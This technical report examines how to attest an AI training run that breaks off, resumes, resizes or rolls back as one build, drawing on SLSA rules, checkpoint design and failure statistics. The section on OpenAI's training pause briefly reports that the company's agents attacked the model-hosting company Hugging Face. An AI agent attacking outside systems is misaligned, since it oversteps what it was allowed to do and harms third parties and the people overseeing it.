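# Attesting an interrupted, resumed or resized AI training run as one build

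## How training runs break off and resume

Training is the computation that turns an untrained network into a usable AI model. A cluster of accelerators (GPUs or similar chips) reads a batch of data, works out how to change the model's weights to reduce its error, and applies the change. Each batch is one step, and a large model takes many thousands of steps over weeks or months. Machines fail, schedulers reclaim hardware for other work, and engineers stop the job to fix or change something. Developers therefore save the state of the computation at intervals and resume from a saved copy. A run, meaning all the executions that a developer presents as the training of one model, is in practice a series of separate jobs in which each later job starts from files saved by an earlier one.

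This matters to anyone who wants proof of where a model came from. Software publishers can attach a signed statement to a program, naming the source code and the build system behind it. This is fairly easy because most builds are short and a failed one starts over. If a memory chip fails on day nine of a two-month training run, the operators resume the run instead of restarting it. Each uninterrupted execution, from the checkpoint it starts from to the last one it saves, is called a segment. Whoever signs a statement about such a run has to decide whether segments that ran on different days, on different machines and sometimes with different code still amount to one build.

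### What a checkpoint has to contain

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the training state at a given step. People also use the word for the weight files that developers publish, which are enough to use a model but not enough to continue training it. Many large runs use the Adam optimizer, which keeps two running averages for every weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares, and uses them to scale each update. The Olmo-core training library keeps a main copy of each weight and both averages in 32-bit precision, according to *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026). Together these take 12 bytes per weight, compared with 2 bytes for a 16-bit working copy.

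A checkpoint that can resume training is much larger than the weights alone. *FlashNext-RL* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning on a Qwen model, describes a resumable checkpoint of 923 GB and a weights-only export of about 225 GB. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 7.7 TB for a full pretraining checkpoint of Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model from the company Reflection. The weights alone, at two bytes each, would fill about 1 TB. The optimizer values are also harder to replace than the weights. In *PHOENIX*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that in common setups several groups of GPUs hold identical copies of the weights, while each GPU holds only its own slice of the optimizer values. If a node fails permanently, its weights survive on a healthy peer, but its optimizer slice is lost unless someone saved it elsewhere.

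The rest of the training state is small and easy to forget. It includes the learning-rate schedule (how large the updates should be at this point), the state of the random-number generators, the position in the data, and the code and configuration. The data position is often more than a single number. *Zephon* (2026) describes a data loader in which each process owns a subset of parallel data streams, so the checkpoint must merge the state of every stream into one global record for the run to resume on a different number of GPUs.

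*CropCop* (2026), a report on a small plant-disease classifier, has one of the more careful lists of what to save, because its training ran on Kaggle, a notebook service that cuts sessions off after a time limit. The saved state covers the model, optimizer, schedule, precision scaling, random number generators, epoch, sample offset, step count and a fingerprint of the configuration. At startup the code also checks fingerprints of the dataset. These measures are meant to stop an interrupted session from "silently becoming a different experiment", which a provenance record for a large run would also have to rule out.

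*Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) sets exact recovery as a design goal, meaning that after a failure, the model state and loss at every completed step should match those of a run without failures. This requires the same batches, random sequences, initial state and configuration, as well as deterministic execution. No file can supply deterministic execution. The paper also separates the model state from the process state, such as network connections and memory buffers, which a new process can rebuild from scratch.

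*SOLAR* (2026) tests restoration directly. Its method uses a small learned controller to set the learning rate. The experimenters forced an eightfold spike in that rate and then restored an earlier checkpoint. The restored run stayed within 3×10⁻⁷ of the reference and drew identical samples. However, the method deliberately does not roll back what the controller learned from the failure, so anyone repeating a later segment from the restored checkpoint alone would lack an input that shaped it.

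### Preemption, replacement, resizing and rollback

Preemption means that a scheduler takes machines away from a running job to give them to more important work. It often comes with a warning, which leaves time for a last checkpoint. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system at WeChat that attempts an extra checkpoint when online services need the training machines back. *TrainMover* (2024) distinguishes expected interruptions, such as scheduled maintenance, from unexpected ones, such as a GPU crash. A crash leaves no time for another checkpoint, so the job loses everything since the previous one.

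Node replacement swaps a failed server for a healthy one. Reflection keeps two of the 18 nodes in each rack as warm spares, which run lower-priority work until the main job needs them. A trainer failure there still means restarting the whole job from a checkpoint, although newer systems can replace a node while the others stay up. Some failures need no new hardware. Kim and colleagues cite production figures from ByteDance in which a restart on the same machines resolved 22.7% of failures across 19 large jobs. On a shared cluster, the scheduler may also record each restart as a new job. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) says that its team had to submit a new job by hand every time an error stopped training, so one run had multiple job numbers.

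Elastic resizing continues a run on more or fewer accelerators. It usually changes the parallelism layout, which is how the model's tensors and work are divided among the accelerators, so the saved state needs resharding to fit the new layout. Reflection resized the Beam trainer across five such layouts during about four weeks of reinforcement learning, and describes all of them as one training lineage.

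Unlike all of these, a training rollback can happen when the hardware is working perfectly. The team decides to go back to an earlier checkpoint, typically because the loss (the error measure that training tries to reduce) has jumped and not come down. It often changes something, such as the learning rate or the data, before continuing. *MoFa* (2025), a paper on predicting training performance, lists hyperparameter tuning among the ordinary human causes of interruption. Security writers use "rollback" for an attack that feeds a system an old but validly signed or encrypted state as if it were the latest. In this report, that is called a stale-state attack.

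Crashes and training rollbacks both leave discarded steps, which the cluster executed but which contributed nothing to the final model. The steps that did contribute are called lineage steps. Reflection measures efficiency as goodput, which is the time spent on steps retained in the final trajectory divided by the total duration. Goodput was 77.0% over the 21.9 days of Beam's pretraining. The rest of the time went to failures, recovery, lost progress and 1.7 days of other uses of the cluster.

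Code can also change at a restart. Reflection's engineers cut a release branch of the training code that was meant to stay fixed for the whole run. But they added a fix for expiring credentials during the run, and they deliberately relaunched for the final 20% of the steps with a set of infrastructure repairs. The changes they list affect alert thresholds, checkpoint frequency and fault detection, which should not alter the mathematics of training, but a strict comparison of the code before and after would still fail.

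### How often runs break off

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions during 54 days of pretraining on Meta's cluster of up to 16,384 GPUs. Of these, 47 were planned and 419 were unexpected, which is about one unexpected interruption every three hours. Confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused about 78% of the unexpected interruptions. Even so, more than 90% of the time went to useful training.

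Newer figures cover larger and smaller clusters. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) lists 678 unexpected interruptions of a recurring Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. Faulty GPU memory was the largest single cause, at 22.9%. Beam's pretraining went through 103 recoveries. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) records 17 failures over 55 days on a cluster of 504 GPUs. Dividing the counts by cluster size makes them roughly comparable.

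| Source | GPUs | Reported interruptions | Per 1,000 GPUs per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | up to 16,384 | 419 unexpected in 54 days | 0.47 |
| Salpekar and colleagues | about 32,000 | 2.3 per 1,000 servers per day | 0.29, at eight GPUs per server |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | 6,144 | 103 recoveries in 21.9 days | 0.77 |
| *From Detection to Recovery* | 504 | 17 failures in 55 days | 0.61 |

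These counts do not cover quite the same events, so the last column is only a rough guide. Still, the rates differ by at most a factor of three while the clusters differ in size by a factor of sixty, so the number of breaks in a run depends mostly on how many chips it uses and for how long. The 504-GPU cluster failed about every three days, while Beam's training had to recover about every five hours.

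Salpekar and colleagues give a rate of one failure every 18 minutes for 100,000 GPUs. Their own 32,000-GPU figure implies a much lower rate at that scale, one every 50 minutes, assuming eight GPUs per server. *From Detection to Recovery* cites an estimate of one every 30 minutes. At any of these rates, a month of training would break into many hundreds of pieces if every failure forced a restart.

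After each break, a job has to repeat some work. If it saves a checkpoint every K steps and failures happen at random moments, Xie and colleagues estimate that it repeats about (K − 1)/2 steps on average. With a checkpoint every 100 steps and 20 seconds per step, each failure loses about 16 minutes of training, not counting the restart.

Whether a failure has to stop the whole job depends on how the machines share the work, and until recently no one had compared the options side by side. *FAILBENCH* (Aljbab and Barrak, 2026) did so on a small scale, pairing seven ways of distributing training with eight recovery mechanisms and a baseline without any. On a cluster of eight V100 GPUs, Aljbab and Barrak killed one worker process, two at once, or three in succession 30 seconds apart. They report 142 combinations.

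Without a recovery mechanism, six configurations halted after a single crash, including all the tightly synchronized layouts that large language models use. The surviving workers took about ten minutes to detect the crash because of a default timeout in PyTorch. In the setup where the timeout was varied, setting it to 30 seconds led to detection after 30 seconds. Two less tightly synchronized designs kept running. In one, a central server stopped waiting for the dead worker, and throughput fell by about 14%. In the other, where workers average their weights with neighbours, throughput rose by 17.9% with no detectable gain in learning. These two designs are awkward to attest because the set of machines changed in the middle of a segment, with no restart to mark when.

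No recovery mechanism was best in every setup. In one common setup, periodic saving to disk slowed training by 0.5%. Copying the state into another machine's memory slowed it by 3.8% but was expected to allow a restore in about 17 milliseconds. In other layouts, the same copying slowed training by as much as 176%. Saving only on a warning did not slow normal operation, but it was useless when a failure came without one.

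The recovery times need caution because Aljbab and Barrak directly observed a recovery or continuation in only 10 of the 133 workable combinations and calculated lower bounds for the rest. Their models were also tiny by current standards, and they tested only clean crashes, not silent data corruption or malicious behaviour. FailBench is good evidence of which designs stop when a machine fails, but it does not test whether the restored state is correct.

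### Digests, signatures and provenance

Checking the restored state begins with a digest, a short string that a cryptographic hash function computes from a file. Changing a single bit of the file changes the digest, and if the hash function is sound, nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same digest. A checkpoint of several terabytes consists of many files, so in practice one computes a digest for each file and then a digest of the list of digests.

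A digital signature ties a digest to the signer's private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed the exact bytes the digest was computed from. An attestation is a signed, machine-readable claim about an artifact or an execution, for instance that a file passed a certain test. Provenance is an attestation about origin, which records what was produced, by which platform, from which inputs and with which parameters. Software publishers issue provenance under the SLSA framework, whose stricter levels also require builds to run in isolation from one another.

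There are two obvious ways to apply this to a training run. The platform can sign a segment record for each segment, containing the digests of its input and output checkpoints. Or someone can sign one run-level statement at the end that covers everything. The two approaches differ in how they expose the gap between one segment's last attested state and the next segment's first.

A valid signature shows who made a claim, but not whether the claim is true. Similarly, an intact checkpoint file can contain faulty values. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 of their interruptions to numerical faults on seven machines. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters, out of two trillion, jumped by more than ten million. A checkpoint saved at that moment would still have had a valid digest.

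### Four attackers

How useful a record is depends on which attackers it must withstand. The weakest is an outsider who can only write to checkpoint storage, perhaps with a stolen password. They can alter a file, delete it or replace it with an older one. They cannot sign records, so checking digests against signed records exposes an altered file, but may miss an older one that still has its genuine record.

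An insider who can launch jobs is harder to handle, because the platform will sign truthful provenance for whatever an employee with ordinary cluster access runs. The insider can start from a real checkpoint, train for a few hundred steps on data they chose, and obtain a genuine record for the result. The defence then has to come from rules about which segments may join the run.

The infrastructure operator, either a cloud company or the cluster's administrators, controls the machines. Without special hardware protection, the operator can read and change memory, restore disks to an earlier state, and decide when a job stops and where it resumes. Because failures are frequent, an interruption the operator causes deliberately attracts no attention among hundreds of others.

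The fourth attacker is the developer, who lies to an outside verifier such as a regulator, a customer or the other party to an agreement. The other three attackers act against the developer's interests. The developer owns the code, the data and often the signing keys, and may not need to forge anything, because signing accurate records for some segments and leaving out the rest could be enough to mislead the verifier.

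### An example run

An invented run, much smaller than the real ones, illustrates these cases. It is planned to end at step 10,000, uses one batch per step and saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. Segment A starts on 64 GPUs and crashes at step 3,200, so the last usable checkpoint is from step 3,000. Segment B resumes from that checkpoint on 64 GPUs and reaches step 6,000, where the loss spikes. The team goes back to the step 5,000 checkpoint, decides to skip 100 bad batches, and continues as segment C on 32 GPUs. A step takes 10 seconds on 64 GPUs and 20 seconds on 32.

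| Segment | Starts from | Reaches | GPUs | Steps executed | Steps discarded | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3,200 | 64 | 3,200 | 200 | 8.9 |
| B | 3,000 | 6,000 | 64 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 8.3 |
| C | 5,000 | 10,000 | 32 | 5,000 | 0 | 27.8 |
| Total | | | | 11,200 | 1,200 | 45.0 |

The cluster executes 11,200 steps: 10,000 lineage steps and 1,200 discarded ones. Every step takes 640 GPU-seconds on either number of GPUs, so the whole run uses about 1,991 GPU-hours. About 213 of those go to the discarded steps and have no effect on the final weights. At the end, the step counter is at 10,000 and the data position is at batch 10,100. They differ because of the skipped batches.

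The run trains two ranges of steps twice. Segment B repeats steps 3,001 to 3,200 with the same data as segment A, and under deterministic execution it would produce the same numbers. Segment C repeats steps 5,001 to 6,000 with a different selection of batches and on different hardware. Storage therefore holds two complete checkpoints for step 6,000, both from authorized jobs of the same run. Only the one from segment C is an ancestor of the final model.

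## When several executions count as one build

In the example run, segments A, B and C ran as three separate jobs, and some of what A and B computed never reached the final model. Whether the three jobs count as one build depends on the definition of a build. The standard that software publishers already use is the obvious place to look for that definition.

### SLSA's build model

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how well a software build resists tampering. Level 1 of its Build track requires provenance to exist. Level 2 requires a hosted platform to generate and sign it. Level 3 requires the platform to isolate builds from one another and prevent them from accessing the signing key.

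A build starts when a user submits external parameters, such as which repository and which script to use. The control plane, a part of the platform that the user cannot change, fetches an initial set of dependencies, prepares an environment and starts the user's steps inside it. Those steps can do anything, including fetching more inputs. At the end, the control plane writes the provenance. A build runs in a single build environment, but that environment can consist of many machines and the definition has no time limit, so a two-month job on thousands of GPUs fits. The definition does not cover what happens when the environment disappears and another one takes over its work.

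Three Level 3 rules in version 1.2 of SLSA affect whether several executions can count as one build. The platform must give each build a fresh environment, and no build may influence the environment of a later one. No build may put false entries into a cache that another build uses, so the output must be identical with or without the cache. More generally, nothing outside a build may influence it unless the build requests it, even if the influence comes from another build of the same project.

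A resumed training job appears to break these rules, since a checkpoint exists to let one job influence the next. Whether it does depends on how one classifies the checkpoint, which could be internal state, a cache entry or a declared input. SLSA's chapters on terminology, build requirements and threats do not mention training checkpoints or resumed builds. No ruling on resumed training has turned up from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which hosts SLSA, or from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), although one may exist. OpenSSF's *Tech Talk Securing AI Lifecycle* (2025) had model signing on its agenda, but a signature on a model file does not depend on how many builds produced the file. For now, the classification has to rest on argument.

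### The checkpoint as internal state

One can treat the run as a single long build that sometimes writes its memory to disk. The argument goes like this:

1. A build may use many machines and take any length of time.
2. If a process saves its state and later reads back the same state, nothing from outside has influenced it.
3. The platform can guarantee that the process reads back the same state.
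4. So a run that stops and resumes is still one build.

The rule about later builds then has nothing to apply to, because there is no later build.

The third premise requires users to trust more of the infrastructure. SLSA defines a build platform to include all the software, hardware, people and organizations that users must trust to execute the build faithfully. Here, that includes the checkpoint storage, which has to return the right bytes, the scheduler, which has to start the right job from the right checkpoint, and the administrators of both. Even if the storage works correctly, the platform also needs a reliable record of which checkpoint the run should continue from, because the storage in the example run holds two genuine checkpoints for step 6,000.

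The control plane could reduce this trust by recording a digest when a job saves a checkpoint and checking it before a restart. In *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a Google white paper, Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) similarly prefer to sign every checkpoint of long jobs on shared machines, so that an attacker cannot make an interrupted job load a corrupted checkpoint. Their signing library leaves this off by default because checkpoints are huge and signing them can cause delays.

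People also intervene during training runs. The Salamandra team resubmitted its job by hand after every error, and in the example run someone decided to go back to step 5,000 and skip 100 batches. SLSA describes a similar case in which a project owner logs into a running build and alters it. At Level 3 the provenance has to list that access among the external parameters, and verification then fails because the parameters do not match what the verifier expected. A training rollback in the middle of a build would need the same treatment. A single provenance document for the whole run would have to list every such intervention, and the verifier would need a way to decide which ones were acceptable.

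According to SLSA's *Build Env Track Basics*, a draft extension of the standard, the Build track, including Level 3, "assumes full trust in the build environment" and has no requirements for verifying its integrity. That simplification is reasonable for a short build on one virtual machine, but it is a much bigger assumption for an environment that lasts two months and loses a machine every few hours.

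### The checkpoint as a cache entry

Build platforms often keep intermediate results, such as compiled files, so that later builds can skip the work of producing them. SLSA defines a build cache as storage that maps intermediate artifacts to their explicit inputs. The step 3,000 checkpoint looks like such an artifact, since it is the result of training with known code on known data for 3,000 steps, and segment B loads it to avoid repeating them. The cache rule then has strong consequences:

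1. The output must be identical whether or not the build uses the cache.
2. Without the cache, segment B would have to train from step 0.
3. So the model that B produces from the checkpoint must match, bit for bit, the model it would have produced from step 0.
4. This is only possible if training is bit-exact across all the steps and all the hardware involved.

Training often fails this test, because just adding numbers in a different order can change the last digits of a result. The restored run in the *SOLAR* experiment stayed within 3×10⁻⁷ of its reference, but any difference at all changes the digest. Segment C makes a match even harder because it ran on 32 GPUs. A rebuild without the cache would have to switch from 64 GPUs to 32 at step 5,000 to have much chance of producing the same digest.

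This may take the rule too literally. SLSA does not require reproducible builds, so two builds of the same program may differ even when neither uses a cache. The rule may only mean that the cache must not add any influence of its own, which would fit the rule's purpose of stopping one build from planting malicious files for another. But that reading leaves the verifier without a test, because if two training runs differ anyway, comparing their outputs cannot separate harmless numerical noise from the effect of an altered checkpoint.

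To defend against cache poisoning, SLSA recommends that the platform index each cache entry by everything that went into it, and that either only the control plane can write to the cache or each entry has its own Level 3 provenance. Training jobs normally write their own checkpoints, so restricting writes to the control plane would mean changing how they save. Giving each entry its own provenance would produce a signed record of each checkpoint's inputs, which is essentially a segment record. The cache reading would then be the same as the declared-input reading, except that it also requires bit-exact training.

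### Reusing test results after a restart

Caching works better for test results than for training state. In *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026) study when a signed result from an earlier check, such as a data scan or a fairness evaluation, can replace a fresh one after the pipeline changes. They count an old result as valid if an authorized signer produced it, it has not expired, the check passed, and the digests of the check's rules, its deployment context and all its declared inputs still match.

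Reusing valid results leads to the same release decision as rerunning every check if four conditions hold. The declared inputs must cover everything that can change the result. The pipeline must compare each input by digest or by an equivalence rule set in advance. The check must be deterministic, or reuse and rerunning must apply the same statistical decision rule. The release gate must enforce these conditions itself, without relying on the software that chose which checks to run. Allowing statistical rules makes these conditions more forgiving than SLSA's cache rule. A model can pass a benchmark despite small numerical differences that change its checkpoint's digest.

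The weakness is that the list of declared inputs can be incomplete. In Mukhopadhyay and Nalla's tests, a gate that enforced these conditions blocked eight of nine manipulations, while one that only verified signatures blocked three. No gate caught the ninth, an undeclared input. To see how common such omissions are, they replayed 38,083 code changes from 714 public projects that use Data Version Control, a tool that repeats a pipeline stage only when a declared input has changed. Reuse avoided 83.4% of stage executions, but in 3.3% of the changes the tool reused a stage whose code or configuration had changed. This happened in 31% of the projects.

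A manual audit of 40 such cases confirmed 36. Automatically adding the code that each stage imports reduced the rate to 0.4%, while avoiding 81.6% of the executions. The projects are public and have a median of four stages, so these percentages may not apply to large training runs. The analysis also misses dynamically loaded code, so the real rate could be higher.

In the example run, a scan of the dataset for forbidden documents would still be valid for segment C, because skipping 100 batches only removes data, but a check that the run uses every batch exactly once would no longer be valid. The platform would know to repeat that check only if the check had declared the selection of batches as an input. An evaluation of the step 5,000 checkpoint remains good evidence about that checkpoint, but not about the final model.

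### The checkpoint as a declared input

The remaining option is to treat each job as a separate build that takes a checkpoint as one of its inputs. SLSA allows a build to fetch input artifacts when it starts or while it runs, and explicitly includes the temporary outputs of other builds among the possible inputs. It forbids outside influence only where the build did not request it. A resumed job that starts in a fresh environment and requests a checkpoint by its digest can therefore satisfy Level 3 without bit-exact training. It doesn't need trusted storage either, because it can check the digest when it loads the file.

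This reading fits the standard best, but it turns one run into many builds. The example run becomes three builds, and Llama 3's pretraining becomes 467 if each of its 466 interruptions ended a job. The last build's provenance also covers much less than a reader might assume. SLSA levels apply to one build at a time and do not depend on the levels of its inputs, so the final model in the example run could have Level 3 provenance from segment C even if nobody had recorded anything about A and B. That provenance would cover steps 5,001 to 10,000, half of the lineage steps. An insider could also load an arbitrary checkpoint, train it for one step and receive genuine Level 3 provenance for the result.

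A careful verifier can catch this only if the provenance identifies the starting checkpoint. Level 3 requires a complete list of external parameters but only a best-effort list of dependencies. If the operator passes the checkpoint's digest to the job as a launch parameter, the verifier can compare it with the expected value. If the training script instead loads the newest file in a folder, the provenance may not mention the checkpoint.

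SLSA also lets the user's own build steps report the digest of the output. According to the specification, this is harmless because any build could have copied an existing file from its input to its output. That holds for an ordinary program, since the verifier rejects anything from the wrong source repository. But for a training segment, the record links a job to a checkpoint without proving that the job computed the checkpoint.

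### Why Level 3 is hard for training

Google based SLSA on its internal system for controlling which programs may run on its clusters, so its experience with models is relevant. Chaudhuri and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the higher levels are particularly hard to reach for models because training is "long, resource-intensive, and difficult to sandbox". According to them, training often consists of improvised steps that no central configuration records, it may move between systems, and it uses specialized hardware that complicates the usual isolation methods. Many training libraries also let engineers feed new data or code into a running job because restarting is so expensive. SLSA's rules would require the provenance to capture each such addition.

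Their ideal solution is a sandbox in which each job can access only a specified list of inputs and outputs. They expected this to be difficult and costly. As a substitute, Google was exploring ways to reconstruct a model's inputs from the logs of its storage systems, which record file accesses even if the training code does not report them. However, these low-level logs are hard to match to particular models and datasets.

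Chaudhuri and colleagues said they were working on extending SLSA with rules for source code and dependencies. Version 1.2 added the source-code rules in November 2025, but the SLSA project was still developing the Dependency and Build Environment tracks. A month later, in *Supply Chain Robots, Electric Sheep, and SLSA*, Smith (2025) still listed reproducible builds and builds without undeclared dependencies as things he would like to see beyond Level 3.

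The Build Environment track is the more relevant one for training. The third level in SLSA's draft *Build Env Track Basics* uses hardware to attest the environment in which a build runs. A possible fourth level would add integrity checks while the build is running, which would help with a job that runs for weeks. The draft also requires a hosted build platform and leaves physical machines without virtualization to a future version.

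### What makes it the same run

If each segment is a build, a run is a group of builds, and a verifier needs a rule for deciding which builds belong to the group. There are four plausible criteria. The segments could share the same configuration, so that the digests of their code and settings match. They could all follow a plan the developer declared in advance, covering the data, the number of steps and the permitted changes. They could form an unbroken chain of states back to step 0. Or the same signer could vouch for all of them.

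For the state to count as unbroken, each segment in the final model's ancestry need only start from a state that an earlier segment saved. Requiring each segment to start where the previous one stopped would resemble SLSA's rule for source code, under which a protected branch may only move to a revision that descends from the current one. A training rollback would break such a rule, because segment C descends from step 5,000 and not from segment B's last state at step 6,000. "Same signer" should refer to an identity, not a key, because Sigstore, the signing service that Chaudhuri and colleagues recommend for open models, can use keys that expire shortly after each signature.

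| Case | Same configuration | Same declared plan | Unbroken state | Same signer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node swapped without a stop | Yes | If the plan allows replacements | Yes, if the new node copied it correctly | Yes |
| Code fix at resume | No | If the plan allows such fixes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI's 2026 pause | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Two continuations of one checkpoint | Possible for both | For one, if the plan allows only one | Yes, for both | Possible for both |

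A node swap is the easiest case to accept as one build when the job keeps running throughout. SLSA treats all the machines in a distributed build as one environment, although it does not say whether the set may change halfway through. It is harder to prove that the new node received the right values, because it usually gets its state from another machine's memory, and there may be no saved file or digest to check.

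A code fix made when a run resumes fails the configuration test, and Reflection's infrastructure repairs during Beam's pretraining would have failed it too. SLSA's advice on checking source code suggests a more practical rule of accepting any revision already in an approved branch's history. The verifier then knows the change went through the developer's normal process, but someone still has to judge whether it affects the model. A declared plan can specify in advance who makes that judgement.

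But the developer writes the plan. SLSA calls for some form of authorization, such as review by two people, before anyone changes the expectations that a verifier checks against. This works against a dishonest employee but not a dishonest developer, which SLSA explicitly leaves out of scope. An outside verifier would need a copy of the plan before training starts and a dated record of every amendment. Otherwise the developer could write a plan afterwards that fits whatever happened.

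OpenAI's reinforcement-learning (RL) pause is an example of a long interruption. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company paused some frontier training for two weeks after its agents attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face, and held back certain larger runs for longer. In August, OpenAI wrote that its "largest planned frontier RL run" was still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported on 18 August that smaller-scale training was continuing. *Path to Astra* reports that OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August under new safety and security requirements.

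The word "planned" leaves open whether the run had begun before the hold, while "restarted" suggests that it had. OpenAI does not say whether the run continued from a checkpoint or began again from step 0, or whether its configuration changed. If it continued from an intact checkpoint, the length of the pause does not affect the unbroken-state test, because a digest does not become less reliable over time. A longer pause does, however, give people more time to make unrecorded changes to the state. If the run began again, all the steps from before the pause were discarded.

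The configuration matters more here than in Beam's case. OpenAI's changes included stricter isolation and network controls. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from the results of its own attempts at tasks, so its environment helps produce the training data. Blocking a network connection can change what the model can try, and therefore what it learns. The same change would normally have no effect on pretraining with a fixed dataset. OpenAI also mentions strengthened alignment training, without tying it to this run. If it did apply to this run, the training objective may also have changed.

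Under SLSA's rules for source code, an organization that introduces a new control can claim it only from that revision onward, and must start the claim again if the control lapses. OpenAI could similarly attest that the new requirements applied to every step after 28 August, without making any claim about earlier steps. That would be accurate whether or not the two parts count as the same run.

The hardest case is two runs that continue from one checkpoint. Suppose someone in the example also starts a segment D from the step 5,000 checkpoint, using the same code and settings but selecting different data with a launch parameter. C and D both reach step 10,000. Each has an unbroken history back to step 0, and the same platform signs both. If C and D each belong to the same run as segment A, they should also belong to the same run as each other, yet they produce two different models.

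Defining a run by its final model avoids the contradiction by treating the training as two runs that share their first 5,000 steps. However, anyone who adds up the computing time of both runs will count those steps twice, which adds 889 GPU-hours in this example. The definition also lets the developer wait for both results, present the better model and never mention the other. A plan that allows only one continuation would forbid this, but the verifier could enforce that limit only after discovering D.

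## Recording a run as a graph of checkpoints

Defining a run by its final model only works if a verifier can trace which checkpoints the model came from. A graph records this ancestry. A chronological list of jobs would not be enough, because the example run went back to step 5,000 after reaching step 6,000. The graph's nodes are checkpoints, each with its digest, and its connections are the activities that make one checkpoint from another. A segment trains a checkpoint and saves later ones. A conversion, such as resharding, rewrites a checkpoint in another form without training it. A merge combines several checkpoints into one, usually by averaging their weights.

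### The example run as a graph

In the example run, suppose the 100 bad batches are numbers 5,901 to 6,000. Segment B saved its checkpoints in a layout for 64 GPUs, so the team converts the step 5,000 checkpoint into a copy for 32 GPUs, labeled 5,000*. After step 10,000, the team exports the weights for release without the optimizer values.

```
                             +--B--> 6,000 (B), abandoned
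                             |
0 --A--> 3,000 --B--> 5,000 -+--convert--> 5,000* --C--> 10,000 --export--> weights
```

| Activity | Input | Outputs | Steps executed | Batches read | Reason for ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segment A | 0 | 1,000; 2,000; 3,000 | 1–3,200 | 1–3,200 | Crash |
| Segment B | 3,000 | 4,000; 5,000; 6,000 (B) | 3,001–6,000 | 3,001–6,000 | Team stopped it after a loss spike |
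| Conversion | 5,000 | 5,000* | None | None | Completed |
| Segment C | 5,000* | 6,000 (C); 7,000; 8,000; 9,000; 10,000 | 5,001–10,000 | 5,001–5,900; 6,001–10,100 | Completed |
| Export | 10,000 | Released weights | None | None | Completed |

The last 200 steps of segment A have no node, because their results existed only in the memory of the crashed job. The table shows them only as the difference between A's last executed step (3,200) and its last saved step (3,000). No digest supports the 3,200 figure, which has to come from a log or the scheduler.

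The abandoned branch has a node, 6,000 (B), but segment B's record cannot mark the last 1,000 steps as discarded, because B ended before the team chose where to resume. A verifier has to work out from the graph which steps are lineage steps, since that depends on what later activities use.

Because some batches were skipped, segment C's record needs a list of batch ranges. If it gave only the first and last batch, 5,001 and 10,100, it would cover 5,100 batches for 5,000 steps. A careful reader could tell that 100 batches were skipped, but not which ones.

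### The latest checkpoint may not be an ancestor

Suppose segment C crashes at step 5,500, before its first save. The checkpoint with the highest step number is 6,000 (B), but the most recently written one is 5,000*. A restart script that loads the highest step number would resume the abandoned branch, whose weights were already trained on the bad batches. Loading the newest file would work here, but it would fail if an engineer had just made a converted copy of 6,000 (B) to investigate the loss spike.

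A checkpoint is an ancestor of the final model if the training that produced the model passed through the state saved in it, regardless of the checkpoint's date, file name or step number. The checkpoints for steps 4,000 and 6,000 (C) are ancestors even though no later job read their files. Damage to those two files therefore could not have changed the model, but damage to the file for step 3,000, 5,000 or 5,000* could have if it happened before the next activity read the file.

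### What a segment record contains

The record for segment C needs the fields below. The last column shows where each one goes in the provenance format SLSA recommends.

| Field | Value for segment C | Place in SLSA provenance |
|---|---|---|
| Input checkpoint | Digest of 5,000* | Resolved dependencies |
| Output checkpoints | Five digests, each with its step number | Subject |
| Step range | First 5,001; last saved 10,000; last executed 10,000 | None |
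| Data range | Digest of the dataset; the two ranges of batches | Dataset in resolved dependencies; skipped batches in external parameters |
| Code and configuration | Digest of each | Resolved dependencies |
| Hardware | 32 GPUs, their type and the parallelism layout | External parameters if the user chose it, otherwise internal parameters |
| Reason for ending | Completed | None |
| Previous record | Digest of the conversion's record | None |

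The reason for ending distinguishes a crash or preemption from a human decision. For segment B, the record should also include who stopped the job and why, because this decision led to a different data selection.

The previous record's digest is needed in addition to the input checkpoint's digest because two records can list the same checkpoint as their output if one job merely copied the file. The previous record's digest identifies a single account of where the checkpoint came from. It also makes changes to any earlier record detectable. If someone alters A's record, its digest no longer matches the one in B's record. Including the digest adds a small delay, because the platform has to finish one record before it can complete the next.

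*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) already links records in this way. The signed record of each output contains the hash of the record for every input that passed verification. In preliminary tests, the system slowed the fine-tuning (further training) of two existing types of language model by less than 8%. These tests give little evidence about a pretraining run with hundreds of interruptions.

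"Previous" here refers to ancestry. If the team had gone back to step 2,000, the conversion's record would have pointed to segment A, and a verifier following these links from the final model would never have learned that B existed. A second field, with the digest of the run's most recent record of any kind, would still lead to B. A run with training rollbacks therefore needs both fields.

SLSA's provenance format covers most of the remaining fields. It builds on a more general format from in-toto, a project for signed statements about how people produce software. In-toto's *Statement layer specification* gives each statement a subject, which identifies artifacts by digest, and a predicate, which is a body of a declared type. SLSA provenance is one type of predicate. Its resolved dependencies are an unordered list, so if a segment reads several checkpoints, its provenance has to label the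 one it trains from. The format also has a section for byproducts, but SLSA advises against listing every intermediate file there. Checkpoints that a later segment might start from are outputs, so they belong in the subject.

The format has no standard place for the step range, the reason for ending or the previous record. SLSA allows extension fields, but software must ignore the ones it does not recognize, and ignoring one should never turn a rejection into an acceptance. Putting the previous record's digest in an extension field would break that rule, because a verifier that checks the field might reject segment C for pointing to the wrong predecessor, while a general-purpose tool would ignore the field and accept the segment.

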